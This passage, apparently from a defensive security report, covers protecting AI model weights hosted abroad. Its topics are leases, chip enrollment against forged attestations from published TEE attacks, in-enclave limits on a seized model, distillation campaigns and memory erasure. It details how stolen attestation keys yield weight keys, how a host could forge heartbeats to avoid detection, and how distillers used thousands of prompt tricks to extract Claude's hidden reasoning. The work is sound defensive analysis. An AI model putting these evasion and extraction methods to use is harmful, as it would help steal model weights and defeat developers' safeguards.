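Servers also stay down for the rest of the outage after the lease ends, which averages another 30 minutes under the exponential assumption. Each false shutdown therefore lasts about 38 minutes if every server has its own disk, and a little under two hours for the last server to load from shared storage. With a one-hour lease, total downtime is 1 to 1.5 hours a year in the first case and 3 to 4.3 hours in the second, less than 0.05% of the year in either case.

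On average, this is a small loss of service for protecting a dangerous model, but all the servers stop within ten minutes of one another, so spare machines at the same site can't help a hospital that depends on them. Recovery takes longer if the developer keeps the key B service offline, because someone has to connect it before any server can restart.

Heartbeats cause many more false alarms than leases. With a 20-minute window and the same outages, the receiver would stop trusting the site six to nine times a year. Spina and colleagues recommend redeploying a machine from scratch after any fail verdict, and their draft counts silence as a fail. A developer that followed this advice literally would reload the whole site every time. It would be better to redeploy only after a failed measurement, and to let a machine that only went silent resume if it passes a full attestation before its lease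 runs out.

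## Tying key release to known chips, because attestations can be forged

A lease restrains only the approved program, so it gives no protection if another program receives the weight key. The key service relies on the attestation to tell the approved program from any other. An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key can sign false attestations, and since 2025 researchers have extracted such keys, or the secrets behind them, from Intel and AMD processors. A developer can limit the damage by releasing weight keys only to enrolled chips, whose identities it recorded in advance.

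### What an attacker can do with an attestation key

Suppose an attacker has stolen the attestation key of one genuine chip. The attacker runs an ordinary program outside any enclave and uses it to request key A from the key service. The service replies with a nonce. The program writes a report containing the nonce, the approved image's measurement, the required settings and a public key of its own, then signs it with the stolen attestation key.

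Every check passes, because the signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh. Channel binding doesn't help, because it stops a host from relaying a real enclave's attestation, and here the attacker made the report and holds the matching private key. The service encrypts A to the attacker's public key, and the attacker can then decrypt the weights on any computer. No lease applies, since the approved program never ran.

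Each chip has its own attestation key, so one leak exposes only one chip's identity. But as the test equipment company Keysight (2025) points out, a verifier can't detect that an attestation was signed with a compromised key. If a key service accepts any genuine chip, an attacker could therefore obtain the weight keys by extracting the attestation key from the least guarded chip of that type anywhere in the world.

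### The attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Researchers published three relevant physical attacks in autumn 2025. WireTap broke SGX, Intel's older kind of enclave, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used it to join a test version of the Secret Network blockchain, which sent them the secret seed its trusted machines share. The network released the seed on the basis of an attestation, just as a key service releases A.

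*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and to Intel's TDX. The researchers report that they took a certification key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then approve their own attestation keys and sign any TDX report they liked. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 estimated in earlier work.

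| Attack | Platforms | What the researchers obtained | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory, which can expose SGX attestation keys | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel's certification key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD enclave | Under $1,000 |
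| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | The root seed behind the chip's attestation keys | Software only |

The AMD result in TEE.fail was narrower than the Intel one because the keys belonged to a program inside the confidential virtual machine, not to AMD's attestation system. A later paper, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), went further with BadFuse, an attack on AMD's older Milan server processors. AMD derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version from a seed in the chip, so that a flaw in old firmware shouldn't expose the keys of newer versions. BadFuse extracts that seed. An attacker could then sign as if the chip ran the latest firmware, and requiring a minimum firmware version in the release policy would not stop this.

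Chuang and colleagues also defeated GPU attestation, although they don't report extracting an NVIDIA key. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads outside any enclave while still passing the check. The researchers explain in SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's attestation, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that the GPU belongs to the machine requesting the key.

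Intel and AMD consider these physical attacks out of scope. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as a vulnerability, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel also told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. Later chips may fix the problem, but a developer deploying in late 2026 has to use existing ones.

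Some hardware offers partial protection. Intel says an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's firmware now checks for redirected memory at startup and reports in the attestation that it completed the check. A developer should require each protection where the hardware offers it. However, the makers of Battering RAM say on their website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that their device can start redirecting addresses later, so a startup check alone is weak protection. TEE.fail reads memory traffic without redirecting it, and Intel lists the Xeon 6 among the affected processors.

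### Recording each chip's identity

The developer should enroll machines before they reach the host. It starts each server at its own premises or a trusted supplier's, requests a fresh attestation from every chip and checks the certificates. It then records which CPU and GPUs belong together and which site they will go to. When the server requests a key, the key-release service compares the chips identified in the attestation with that record.

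Sakurai (2026) tested such a system in *TEE Anchor*. Organizations sign a certificate for each of their CPUs, and a verifier compares the CPU's identifier with the one in the certificate. This comparison took only about five milliseconds on Intel TDX. A developer that runs its own key service could instead keep a list of known CPU identifiers. Signed certificates are useful when another party, such as an in-facility broker, has to check the identities.

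| Hardware | Identifier | Where the verifier finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Platform Provisioning ID (PPID) and Platform Instance ID (PIID) | The certificate that accompanies the attestation |
| AMD SEV-SNP | CHIP_ID | The attestation report |
| NVIDIA GPU | The identity key set at manufacture | The GPU's certificate chain |
| NVIDIA switch tray | An attestation key installed before delivery | The tray's certificate chain |

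For Intel chips, the PIID is the better identifier to record because an operation called SGX Factory Reset can replace it with a new one. If the developer resets a machine before enrolling it, a certification key stolen earlier still has a certificate with the old PIID, so the key service rejects it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) sets out Intel's own scheme, also based on the PIID, in which a signed statement names the owner of each machine.

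That protects against theft of the chip's key before the developer bought the chip. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod warns that someone could extract a key months or years before installation, for example from a secondhand processor, and use it later.

An attacker who forges an AMD report can write any CHIP_ID into it, including that of an enrolled chip, so the verifier must also confirm that AMD's certificate ties the signing key to that chip. AMD also lets cloud providers sign attestations with a key it issues to them, called a VLEK. The VLEK's certificate identifies the provider instead of the chip, which is little help when the provider is the host. The release policy should therefore accept only reports signed with the chip's own key.

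GPUs and other equipment that handles the weights need to be enrolled separately. A rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs has 108 identities, not counting the switches that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA installs an attestation key in its switch trays before delivery, so a developer can record their identities too. Intel has released a tool that reads the PIID from a machine's certificates and attestations, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

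### Repairs and replacements

Enrollment records go out of date whenever someone replaces a chip. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, a site with 100 eight-GPU servers needs 40 replacements a year, or about one every nine days. The developer therefore needs a routine for repairs, or its staff will end up approving every new chip the host reports.

Spare chips should come through the developer's supply chain and be enrolled but inactive. If they were active, the host could take one from the storeroom, extract its key and put it back without interrupting any service. The developer should activate a spare only when it goes into a named server, and should disable the chip it replaces at the same time. Otherwise, the host could falsely report a chip as broken and use that chip's key while the developer's list still accepted it.

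A chip that has left the developer's supervision should not return to the list of known chips just because it passes attestation. For an Intel CPU, the developer can inspect the server, order a factory reset under supervision and enroll the new identity. If a device that can read memory is still attached, the attacker could extract the new key too. If BadFuse has exposed an AMD chip's root seed, new firmware won't make its attestations trustworthy again, so the developer should replace the chip.

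Enrollment can also have an expiry date. Intel's draft requires one, partly because it has no way to revoke a single ownership statement. The draft recommends short periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years, which is far too long for a site that a host might seize. A developer that checks every request against its own list can remove a chip immediately.

### Tying a machine to a data center

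Another approach is to prove that a machine is in a trusted data center, where outsiders can't reach it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version called data center execution assurance, which combines the enclave's attestation with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a server started. The cloud provider certifies the TPM as part of its own equipment.

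The verifier compares the two attestations, which cover some of the same startup measurements. When a customer rents a whole server, the enclave's attestation also includes a hash of the public key that verifies the TPM evidence. An attacker who runs the enclave at home and submits TPM evidence from a real data center should fail the check. Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on Intel TDX in Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP currently lacks the runtime measurements their method needs.

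The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a shared register of chips and their physical locations. According to Sakurai, registration can involve an in-person visit by members or radio tags that reveal tampering, and new entries need a majority vote. These checks prevent anyone from quietly adding a chip from home, but they make each addition considerable work.

Both schemes suit a customer who trusts the data center and worries about someone pretending to be in it. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider won't tamper with its own hardware, because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue from a discovered attack than it could gain. A government that seizes the building doesn't depend on that reputation or revenue. After the seizure, the machines are still in the registered place and their TPMs still carry valid certificates, so the site still passes the check.

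A TPM also moves with its server, so a server that a captor has taken elsewhere might still match its old record until someone inspects the site or revokes the certificate.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for auditing private software inside enclaves, recommends a neutral host so that no party with a reason to cheat has physical access to the machine. A developer can use a neutral host for the key service, but not for a model that has to run in the foreign host's building.

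### What enrollment stops

Enrollment greatly reduces the number of people who can use a forged attestation. To request A, an attacker with a copy of the wrapped key must also have a key extracted from a chip on the developer's list, not just from any suitable chip.

| Source of the stolen attestation key | Does enrollment stop a forged request? |
|---|---|
| A chip bought elsewhere | Yes |
| An enrolled chip at another of the developer's sites | Yes, if each site has its own list and wrapping key |
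| An enrolled Intel chip, before the developer reset and enrolled it | Yes, if the list contains only the new PIID |
| An enrolled chip in the hosted building, while release is open | No |
| The same chip, after the developer closes release for the site | The list doesn't, but a developer-side key service refuses every request from the site |

The fourth row is the serious gap, and the published schemes exclude it. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organization's machines and that the organization is responsible for guarding them. In a seizure, the organization running the building is the attacker. If release depends on an in-facility broker, the gap also lasts longer, because the captor can keep submitting forged requests to it after the developer has stopped releasing keys.

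An extraction therefore does the most harm before anyone notices a seizure. For example, a host could take one server down for maintenance in March and extract its key. In April the host sends a forged request, receives A and decrypts the weights. In October its government occupies the building. The developer stops key release within a minute, and every honest enclave erases its copy on time, but the host has already had the weights for six months.

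The host might not need the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, without extracting the platform's attestation key, and used it to obtain the network's master key. A host that could take A from a running enclave this way would not have to send a forged request, so the key service's records would show nothing unusual.

Besides paying for this attack, the host has to work on live equipment without alerting its customer. If it is caught, it could lose the contract and its access to advanced chips. That risk may deter a commercial operator, but it is less likely to deter a state intelligence service that expects to break with the developer anyway.

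### Trying to detect an early extraction

A developer could suspend a chip after any unexplained loss of power and require an inspection before enrolling it again, but it is hard to decide which losses should count as unexplained. A site with 100 servers that each restart about once a month has around 1,200 restarts a year, and the enclave can't distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. The length of the outage is also a poor guide, because attacks can be short. WireTap took under 45 minutes, and Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a press account that describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

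Inspecting 1,200 restarts would be impractical at many sites. The developer could investigate only the gaps that match no repair record or software fault, plus a random sample of the rest. A host that could choose when to act would still have a good chance of escaping inspection, but it couldn't count on escaping for every server.

Trusted staff on site offer the best protection because they can prevent an extraction, while the developer can at most find signs of one in its records afterwards. Staff can watch repairs, seal the server cases and look for equipment that doesn't belong. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes at least five people once leave is included, and keeping two people on every shift takes about ten. The host state could still bar them from the hall or threaten them, so they should hold no keys, and the developer should suspend key release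 if they lose access.

Limiting releases per chip takes less work. If a server normally restarts once a month, the service could allow two releases in 30 days and require human approval for a third. This would catch a careless attacker who sends many requests. But an attacker needs only one successful request to receive A, so no limit above zero prevents the theft.

When a model runs across several servers, the developer can reduce how much of it each key release exposes. If the developer divides the weights among four servers and encrypts each quarter under a different key, one forged identity exposes only a quarter of the model. To get the whole model, the attacker has to compromise all four servers. With the published equipment, that might take hours instead of minutes, and it gives inspectors more chances to notice the attack.

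A duplicate chip identity can also reveal a forgery. If a server already holds a lease and a second request arrives with the same chip identity, either the server has restarted or someone is imitating it. The service can wait for the old lease to expire before releasing the key again. If the original enclave keeps sending heartbeats during the wait, that is good evidence of a forgery, and the service should suspend the chip.

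A careful host can avoid the alarm by permanently shutting down the real enclave, then sending the forged request as though the server had restarted. The replacement program runs the stolen model outside any enclave, answers customers normally and forges each heartbeat. The identity appears only once, and test questions wouldn't expose the switch because the answers come from the right model.

All the measures based on the key service's records therefore work only if the host makes a mistake. Inspectors can catch a careful host only if they can reach the machines before and after every repair. If the host refuses that access, the developer should assume that a determined host could copy any model it runs there, even without an open dispute.

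## Limiting what a seized running model will answer

Even if the chips keep the weights unreadable, a captor can gain a lot from a running model. The developer wrote the enclave's program to answer requests, and until the lease ends, it will keep answering them for whoever controls the network. This gives the captor an inference oracle, a running model it can query freely but whose weights it cannot read. The captor can use the model directly or train another model on its answers. The developer can limit both uses, but only with rules it built into the program before the seizure.

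### Putting the model to work

A few hours with a capable model can be enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who used Claude to break into companies. In one case, starting with a single stolen developer token (a login credential), they gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A captor with 100 copies of a model could run many such attacks at once. The captor could also connect the servers to the internet through its own equipment and block only the traffic to the developer.

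The seized model would still refuse some requests, because the effects of its refusal training are in the weights. Developers often add classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. If the classifiers run on the developer's servers abroad, the captor can bypass them by sending requests straight to the enclave. The developer should put them inside the enclave, where they keep working without a connection.

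Classifiers work best on plainly forbidden content. Anthropic reports that its classifiers reliably guard the biological topics they were designed to restrict. But much advanced biology has both peaceful and harmful uses, and Anthropic considers it necessary to know who is asking about such material. A disconnected enclave can't verify a user's identity, so a captor could pose as a university laboratory.

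### How much text a captor could collect

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires a large amount of text. Suppose a captor seizes 100 copies of a model just after each has renewed a four-hour lease. If each copy produces 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, the captor collects 14.4 billion tokens before the leases run out.

A published measurement gives a lower figure. Asad and Grunseid measured MiniMax-M2.7 producing 5,717 output tokens a second in confidential mode on eight Blackwell GPUs, with 128 simultaneous requests. At that rate, 100 such servers would produce about 8.2 billion tokens in four hours (100 × 5,717 tokens a second × 14,400 seconds).

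MiniMax-M2.7 is fast for its size because it uses only 6 billion of its 229 billion weights for each token. Qwen3.5-397B, which uses 17 billion, produced about 770 tokens a second in a less favorable test, with fewer simultaneous requests, long inputs and short answers. At that speed, the captor would collect about 1.1 billion tokens.

The best comparison is with distillation campaigns that developers have already caught. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns. It did not say how long the exchanges were, so the table shows two possible lengths.

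| Source of the text | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, disclosed in February 2026 | 16 million | 16 billion | 160 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 23 billion | 230 billion |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 121 billion |
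| 100 seized copies, four hours | 8.2 million or 0.8 million | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |

At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the captor would collect about half as much text in four hours as the three companies in the February disclosure did. But that length is probably too short for coding and multi-step tasks, which were the main targets. The AI newsletter Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The seized copies would have to run for three to eight days to produce that much, so a four-hour lease would limit the captor to between 2 and 5.5% of it.

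The captor also needs millions of prompts ready at the start. A state with an AI industry could get them easily. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had taken conversations between their own models and users, fed them to Claude, and trained on its replies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A host that planned the seizure could have its prompts loaded before it cut the cable, while an improvised occupation might waste most of the lease.

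### How far distillation closes the gap

Researchers and governments disagree about how much a rival gains from such text. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and using software tools from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyberattacks even when the exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic gives no figures with these findings and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

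*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), a joint advisory from three US security agencies, goes further. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and says it significantly shortens their development time. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and replied that the United States had itself distilled Chinese models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

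Interconnects is more skeptical. After the February disclosure, its author judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He thought the larger collections could meaningfully improve a model's later training, citing the 20-billion-token fine-tuning set used for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. Text from some teacher models unexpectedly makes the student model worse, and it takes research to find out which text helps.

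DeepSeek's use of Claude has since grown from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million in two weeks, so the judgment that it was too small to matter is out of date. The growth suggests these companies find the text worth collecting, but doesn't measure how much their models improve. By the Olmo comparison, 8.2 billion tokens is about two-fifths of a fine-tuning set. That could noticeably help a captor whose own models are weak in some area, but would be unlikely to give the captor a copy of the seized model.

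A captor that has only the model's answers doesn't have its weights, so it can't retrain the original model to remove its refusals. It could use the answers to train a new model, a process called distillation. Anthropic notes that a distilled model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards, so the captor's new model may be weaker but less restrained.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scored attempts, also limits what a captor can take. Interconnects explains that the model being trained has to generate the attempts itself, which uses most of the computing power, but another model can score them. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which made Claude usable as a scoring system for this kind of training. A captor with its own computers next to the seized servers could use the seized model the same way until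 the lease ended.

### Why account bans and traffic monitoring fail

Developers fight distillation mainly by watching their own traffic. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment methods and request data, some of which led to specific researchers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs in the agencies' advisory, such as accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits.

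These methods already work poorly when the developer can see everything. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Once the captor controls the network, its requests travel to servers in the same building, and the developer receives no record of them. The developer also can't ban the captor's account, because the captor doesn't need one. The enclave could look for suspicious patterns itself, but the captor's equipment supplies the network address on every request, so the captor can make one user's requests appear to come from 10,000 users.

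Monitoring keeps some value if the captor leaves the link up to avoid suspicion, as it might after a secret legal order. The developer could then notice a jump in use or an unusual mix of questions. To limit what the model answers after a cut, however, the developer has to put the rules in the approved program:

| Rule inside the enclave | Effect after the link is cut | Cost to legitimate customers |
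|---|---|---|
| Answer only requests signed by the developer's gateway | The model stops answering almost at once | Every link failure interrupts service |
| Count answers against a quota | The model stops when the allowance runs out | Service can stop on unusually busy days |
| Return text, never probabilities or internal states | The captor gets less from each answer | Customers lose confidence scores and some research uses |
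| Remove debug interfaces | The captor can't read internal data through them | Engineers take longer to fix faults |

Like a lease, all four restrain only the approved program.

### Requests that only the developer can sign

A gateway is a server that checks customers' requests before they reach the model. The developer can run one outside the host country and put its public key in the enclave image. The enclave then rejects any request without the gateway's signature. One version works like this:

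1. The customer's software computes a hash of the prompt and sends only the hash to the gateway.
2. The gateway checks the account and signs a permission containing the hash, a serial number, a maximum answer length and a random number that the enclave recently issued.
3. The customer encrypts the prompt to the enclave's public key and sends it with the permission.
4. The enclave checks the signature, the hash and both numbers, then answers and encrypts the reply to the customer's key.

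The serial number prevents the captor from using one permission twice, and the random number prevents it from saving up unused ones. If the enclave issues a new random number every minute and accepts only the latest two, a stockpile becomes useless within two minutes. The captor can't make new permissions because the signing key is abroad. If the gateway were inside the hosted building, the captor would seize that key too.

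Encrypting the replies also protects legitimate customers' conversations, which are useful as training text. Anthropic reports that proxy operators often save their users' exchanges with American models and sell them to AI companies. A host that could read replies on its own network could collect such text for months before openly seizing the data center.

The gateway adds little delay for customers. If it is 5,000 kilometers away, light in optical fiber needs about 50 milliseconds for the round trip. Using the faster of two software settings on one confidential GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured average waits of 380 to 1,337 milliseconds before the first token of an answer, depending on the load. Real routes are longer than the straight-line distance, but most users would hardly notice the added delay.

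The bigger drawback is lost service. With 12 outages a year averaging 30 minutes each, as the lease calculation assumes, the model would be down for about six hours a year. With a four-hour lease alone, local customers could keep using the model through nearly all of those outages.

The developer also has to choose between keeping prompts private and inspecting them. If the gateway receives only hashes, the developer can't see what customers are asking, so the classifiers in the enclave have to do all the screening. If the gateway receives the full prompts, the developer can screen them too, but the customers' data then leaves the country, which a host with data-sovereignty rules may forbid.

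Customers could instead sign their own requests with keys already registered with the enclave. A hospital would then keep its access during a cable cut, but the host state could order it to hand over its key. The developer should allow this only for customers whose access it is willing to let the host state have.

### Counting answers inside the enclave

The enclave can also count its output and stop at a limit. The developer sends a new allowance with each lease renewal, so once renewals stop, the captor can use only what remains of the last allowance.

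The allowance has to cover ordinary demand. If customers normally use 30% of the site's capacity, they need about 2.5 billion tokens every four hours. An allowance 50% above that is 3.7 billion tokens, which would still let the captor collect 45% of what it could without a quota. A tighter limit would cut off customers on busy days.

A token limit alone also does little to restrict use of the model for grading. A score can be one or two tokens long, so an allowance that permits one 1,000-token essay would also permit hundreds of scores. The program should therefore limit the number of requests as well as the length of the answers.

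With 100 copies, each enclave needs its own share of the allowance. If all of them drew on one shared total, a captor could cut the connections between them and let each use the whole amount. A restart must not refill the allowance, so an in-facility broker that can restart enclaves after a cut would have to record how much each had already used.

A quota is most useful if it shrinks when the enclave loses contact. Suppose the program allows full use for the first ten minutes without a renewal, then drops to 5% of capacity. The captor would get about 340 million tokens in those ten minutes and 390 million in the rest of the four hours. The total, about 0.7 billion, is 9% of the unrestricted figure. The site could still serve some legitimate customers, handling about 640 answers at a time instead of 12,800. A developer could reserve that capacity for hospitals and emergency services but couldn't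 stop a captor from taking their place.

According to Help Net Security, the American agencies' advisory also suggests that providers reduce what suspected distillers get by limiting how deeply the model reasons for them or by sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them. A disconnected enclave could do the same if a smaller model were already loaded, though that model would take up some GPU memory.

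At a hosted site, the program should notify users when it switches to a weaker model, because a doctor whose cable has failed needs to know that the answers now come from that model. For the same reason, the program should never deliberately degrade its answers in secret.

### Returning text and nothing else

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might give Canberra 92% and Sydney 5%. The user sees only "Canberra", but the full list of probabilities also shows which wrong answers the model was most likely to give instead. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a second model, called the student, learns to match those probabilities. Interconnects points out that this method doesn't work through the usual commercial interfaces because they don't expose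 the necessary information.

The enclave should return only text and withhold token probabilities, hidden states (the intermediate numbers inside the model), and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It can enforce this rule without a network connection. Customers who use the probabilities to measure the model's confidence would lose them, but those who use embeddings for document search could get them from a separate, less valuable model.

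A captor can still estimate withheld probabilities by asking the same question many times. If the true chance of the answer "Sydney" is 5%, 1,000 tries would usually give an estimate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. An interface that reports probabilities would give the number in one request, so withholding them works well alongside a quota on requests.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers especially want that text. Alibaba's campaign targeted it. Claude normally returns a coded reference to its reasoning rather than the text, so that it can continue from that reasoning in a later request. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the full text. A hosted enclave should therefore keep the reasoning only for the current session and delete it afterwards. The model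 would then have to redo some of its reasoning when a customer resumes a long task the next day.

Telling the model not to reveal its reasoning is weak protection. In one test that Anthropic describes, a company sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. With 100 seized copies, a captor could make 12,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each in about 21 seconds, and the developer couldn't update the program to block the ones that worked. The output code should remove the reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, although a captor may still persuade the model to repeat parts of it in the answer.

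### Removing debug interfaces

A captor could use some debug interfaces to get the internal data that the text-only rule withholds. NVIDIA's confidential mode already closes several of them. Asad and Grunseid found that it disables detailed tracing of the GPU's work and restricts fine-grained timers, a possible side channel. They had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to get the detailed timings back, and the release policy should forbid that mode.

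The developer has to close the remaining routes in its own software. An inference server may log prompts, send performance data to a monitoring system or save a conversation's working memory to disk to resume it faster. That working memory holds internal states of the model, so the enclave must encrypt it before writing it to the host's disks. The developer must also secure the server's administrative commands, since one that loads new settings could switch token probabilities back on.

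These closures work offline and have little effect on customers while everything runs well. When a fault occurs, however, engineers may have to reproduce it on a machine at the developer's premises, so a repair that would otherwise take minutes can take hours.

### The IETF draft on model extraction

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, would enforce such output rules for each release. Das argues that attestation establishes what kind of machine is running but not whether a particular piece of information may leave it. In the proposed design, the model can compute sensitive information, but a checkpoint verifies the recipient, the type of information and the remaining quota before releasing it, and releases nothing if any check fails.

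In Das's example, a business partner is allowed 100 answers with token probabilities. The model may still compute the 101st, but the checkpoint blocks it. The partner can't get more answers by restoring an old copy of the virtual machine in which the count stands at 20, because the checkpoint uses a count kept in protected storage, much like the counter that guards a sealed key. If two requests arrive when only one answer is left, the checkpoint reserves it for one of them before releasing anything.

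The draft is useful to a developer mainly as a list of ways around a quota. It warns that sensitive data can leave through direct memory access, links to other GPUs, diagnostic tools or shared storage, so controlling only one route is not enough. It also warns that a compromised server program could label sensitive data as ordinary text, so the checkpoint itself has to classify the data.

Das also proposes that the attestation include whether these controls are active. A developer that wrote and measured its own image already knows which output rules it contains. This information would be more useful to an outside customer or regulator, who couldn't identify those rules from a hash alone.

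The proposal has little standing so far. Its only author, Das, describes himself as an independent inventor. The third revision, dated September 6, 2026, is informational, so it isn't meant to become a binding standard, and it expires on March 10, 2027, unless a new version replaces it. In a disclosure published by the IETF (2026), Das listed himself as a patent holder or applicant in connection with the draft, so a company would have to check the license terms before using the design. His test software runs only on an ordinary computer, and nobody has measured how much the checks would slow a real AI service.

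Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes that the model's server sign every output. The signature lets a reader verify which model wrote a text, but it doesn't stop anyone from collecting the text. In a seizure, it could help the captor, who could publish propaganda with a valid signature from the developer's model until readers learned that the key had been revoked. A developer that signs outputs should therefore use a separate signing key for each site.

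Das acknowledges that the checkpoint does nothing against distillation from ordinary text, the method used in most known campaigns. He also concedes that someone with physical possession of the accelerator can usually bypass the checkpoint. A host that seizes the data center has that possession from the first hour, and can attack the memory that holds the decrypted weights while the model is still answering questions.

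## Erasing weights that are already decrypted in memory

A captor that can't get key A from the key service can still try to extract the weights that a running server has already decrypted. Its chances depend on where the server holds those weights, how the hardware protects them there, and what would erase them.

### Where the readable copies are

| Place | What it holds | Protection |
|---|---|---|
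| CPU memory | Key A, keys for the link to the GPUs, weights left over from loading | The processor encrypts it with a key for each virtual machine |
| GPU memory | The weights and the model's notes on each conversation | Access control, and encryption only on some models |
| Caches and registers in both chips | Small pieces of all of these | They are inside the chip |
| Link between CPU and GPU | Weights during loading, then requests and answers | Encrypted |
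| Links between GPUs | Mostly intermediate results, because each GPU keeps its own share of the weights | None on Hopper, encrypted on newer servers |

CPU memory is the easiest to reach physically because it sits on plug-in modules. Encryption makes a copy of a module's contents useless on its own, but physical attacks published in 2025 recovered secrets from CPU enclaves by tapping these modules. A captor that recovered key A this way would not need to attack the GPUs, because key A decrypts the weight file on the host's own disks.

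The developer can reduce what CPU memory holds. A loaded model runs without A, so the program can overwrite A as soon as loading finishes, long before the lease ends. A server that has to reload the model must then request A from the key service again. The loader can also pass the weights through a reused one-gigabyte buffer, so that CPU memory never holds more than a thousandth of a one-terabyte model at a time. However, the CPU enclave still controls the GPUs, so an attacker who took over the enclave could order them to send the weights back.

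### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

NVIDIA's large data center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips sealed into the same package as the processor. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers probing inside the package highly impractical.

Asad and Grunseid claim that the Blackwell B200 keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their own list of what its confidential mode encrypts includes only copies between CPU and GPU, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) suggest an explanation. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the GPU package, encrypts its traffic with that memory, but they don't state this for the B200, which has HBM inside the package. NVIDIA seems to encrypt memory traffic that crosses the circuit board and to rely on the package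 to protect the rest.

| GPU | Where the memory is | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | In the GPU package | No |
| B200 (Blackwell) | In the GPU package | Probably not |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | On the circuit board | Yes, on the way to and from the memory chips |
| Rubin | In the GPU package | NVIDIA's public descriptions don't settle it |

NVIDIA says that confidential computing on Rubin is designed to secure data in use, which could mean encryption or only isolation. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts every bus, but that may not include the wires inside the package. Before deploying, a developer should get written confirmation from NVIDIA of whether Rubin's memory is encrypted, and until then should assume that it is isolated but not encrypted.

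If a chip encrypts its memory, erasing one short key makes everything in it unreadable. On a GPU with unencrypted HBM, destroying keys leaves the weights in memory until something overwrites them or the power goes off. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur can give the impression that erasing a key works on every NVIDIA GPU, because it mentions keys for the GPU's memory that a reset destroys.

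### What someone holding the board can do

The confidential mode blocks outside reads of the GPU's memory and disables the JTAG port, which engineers use to debug chips. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it also limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health data.

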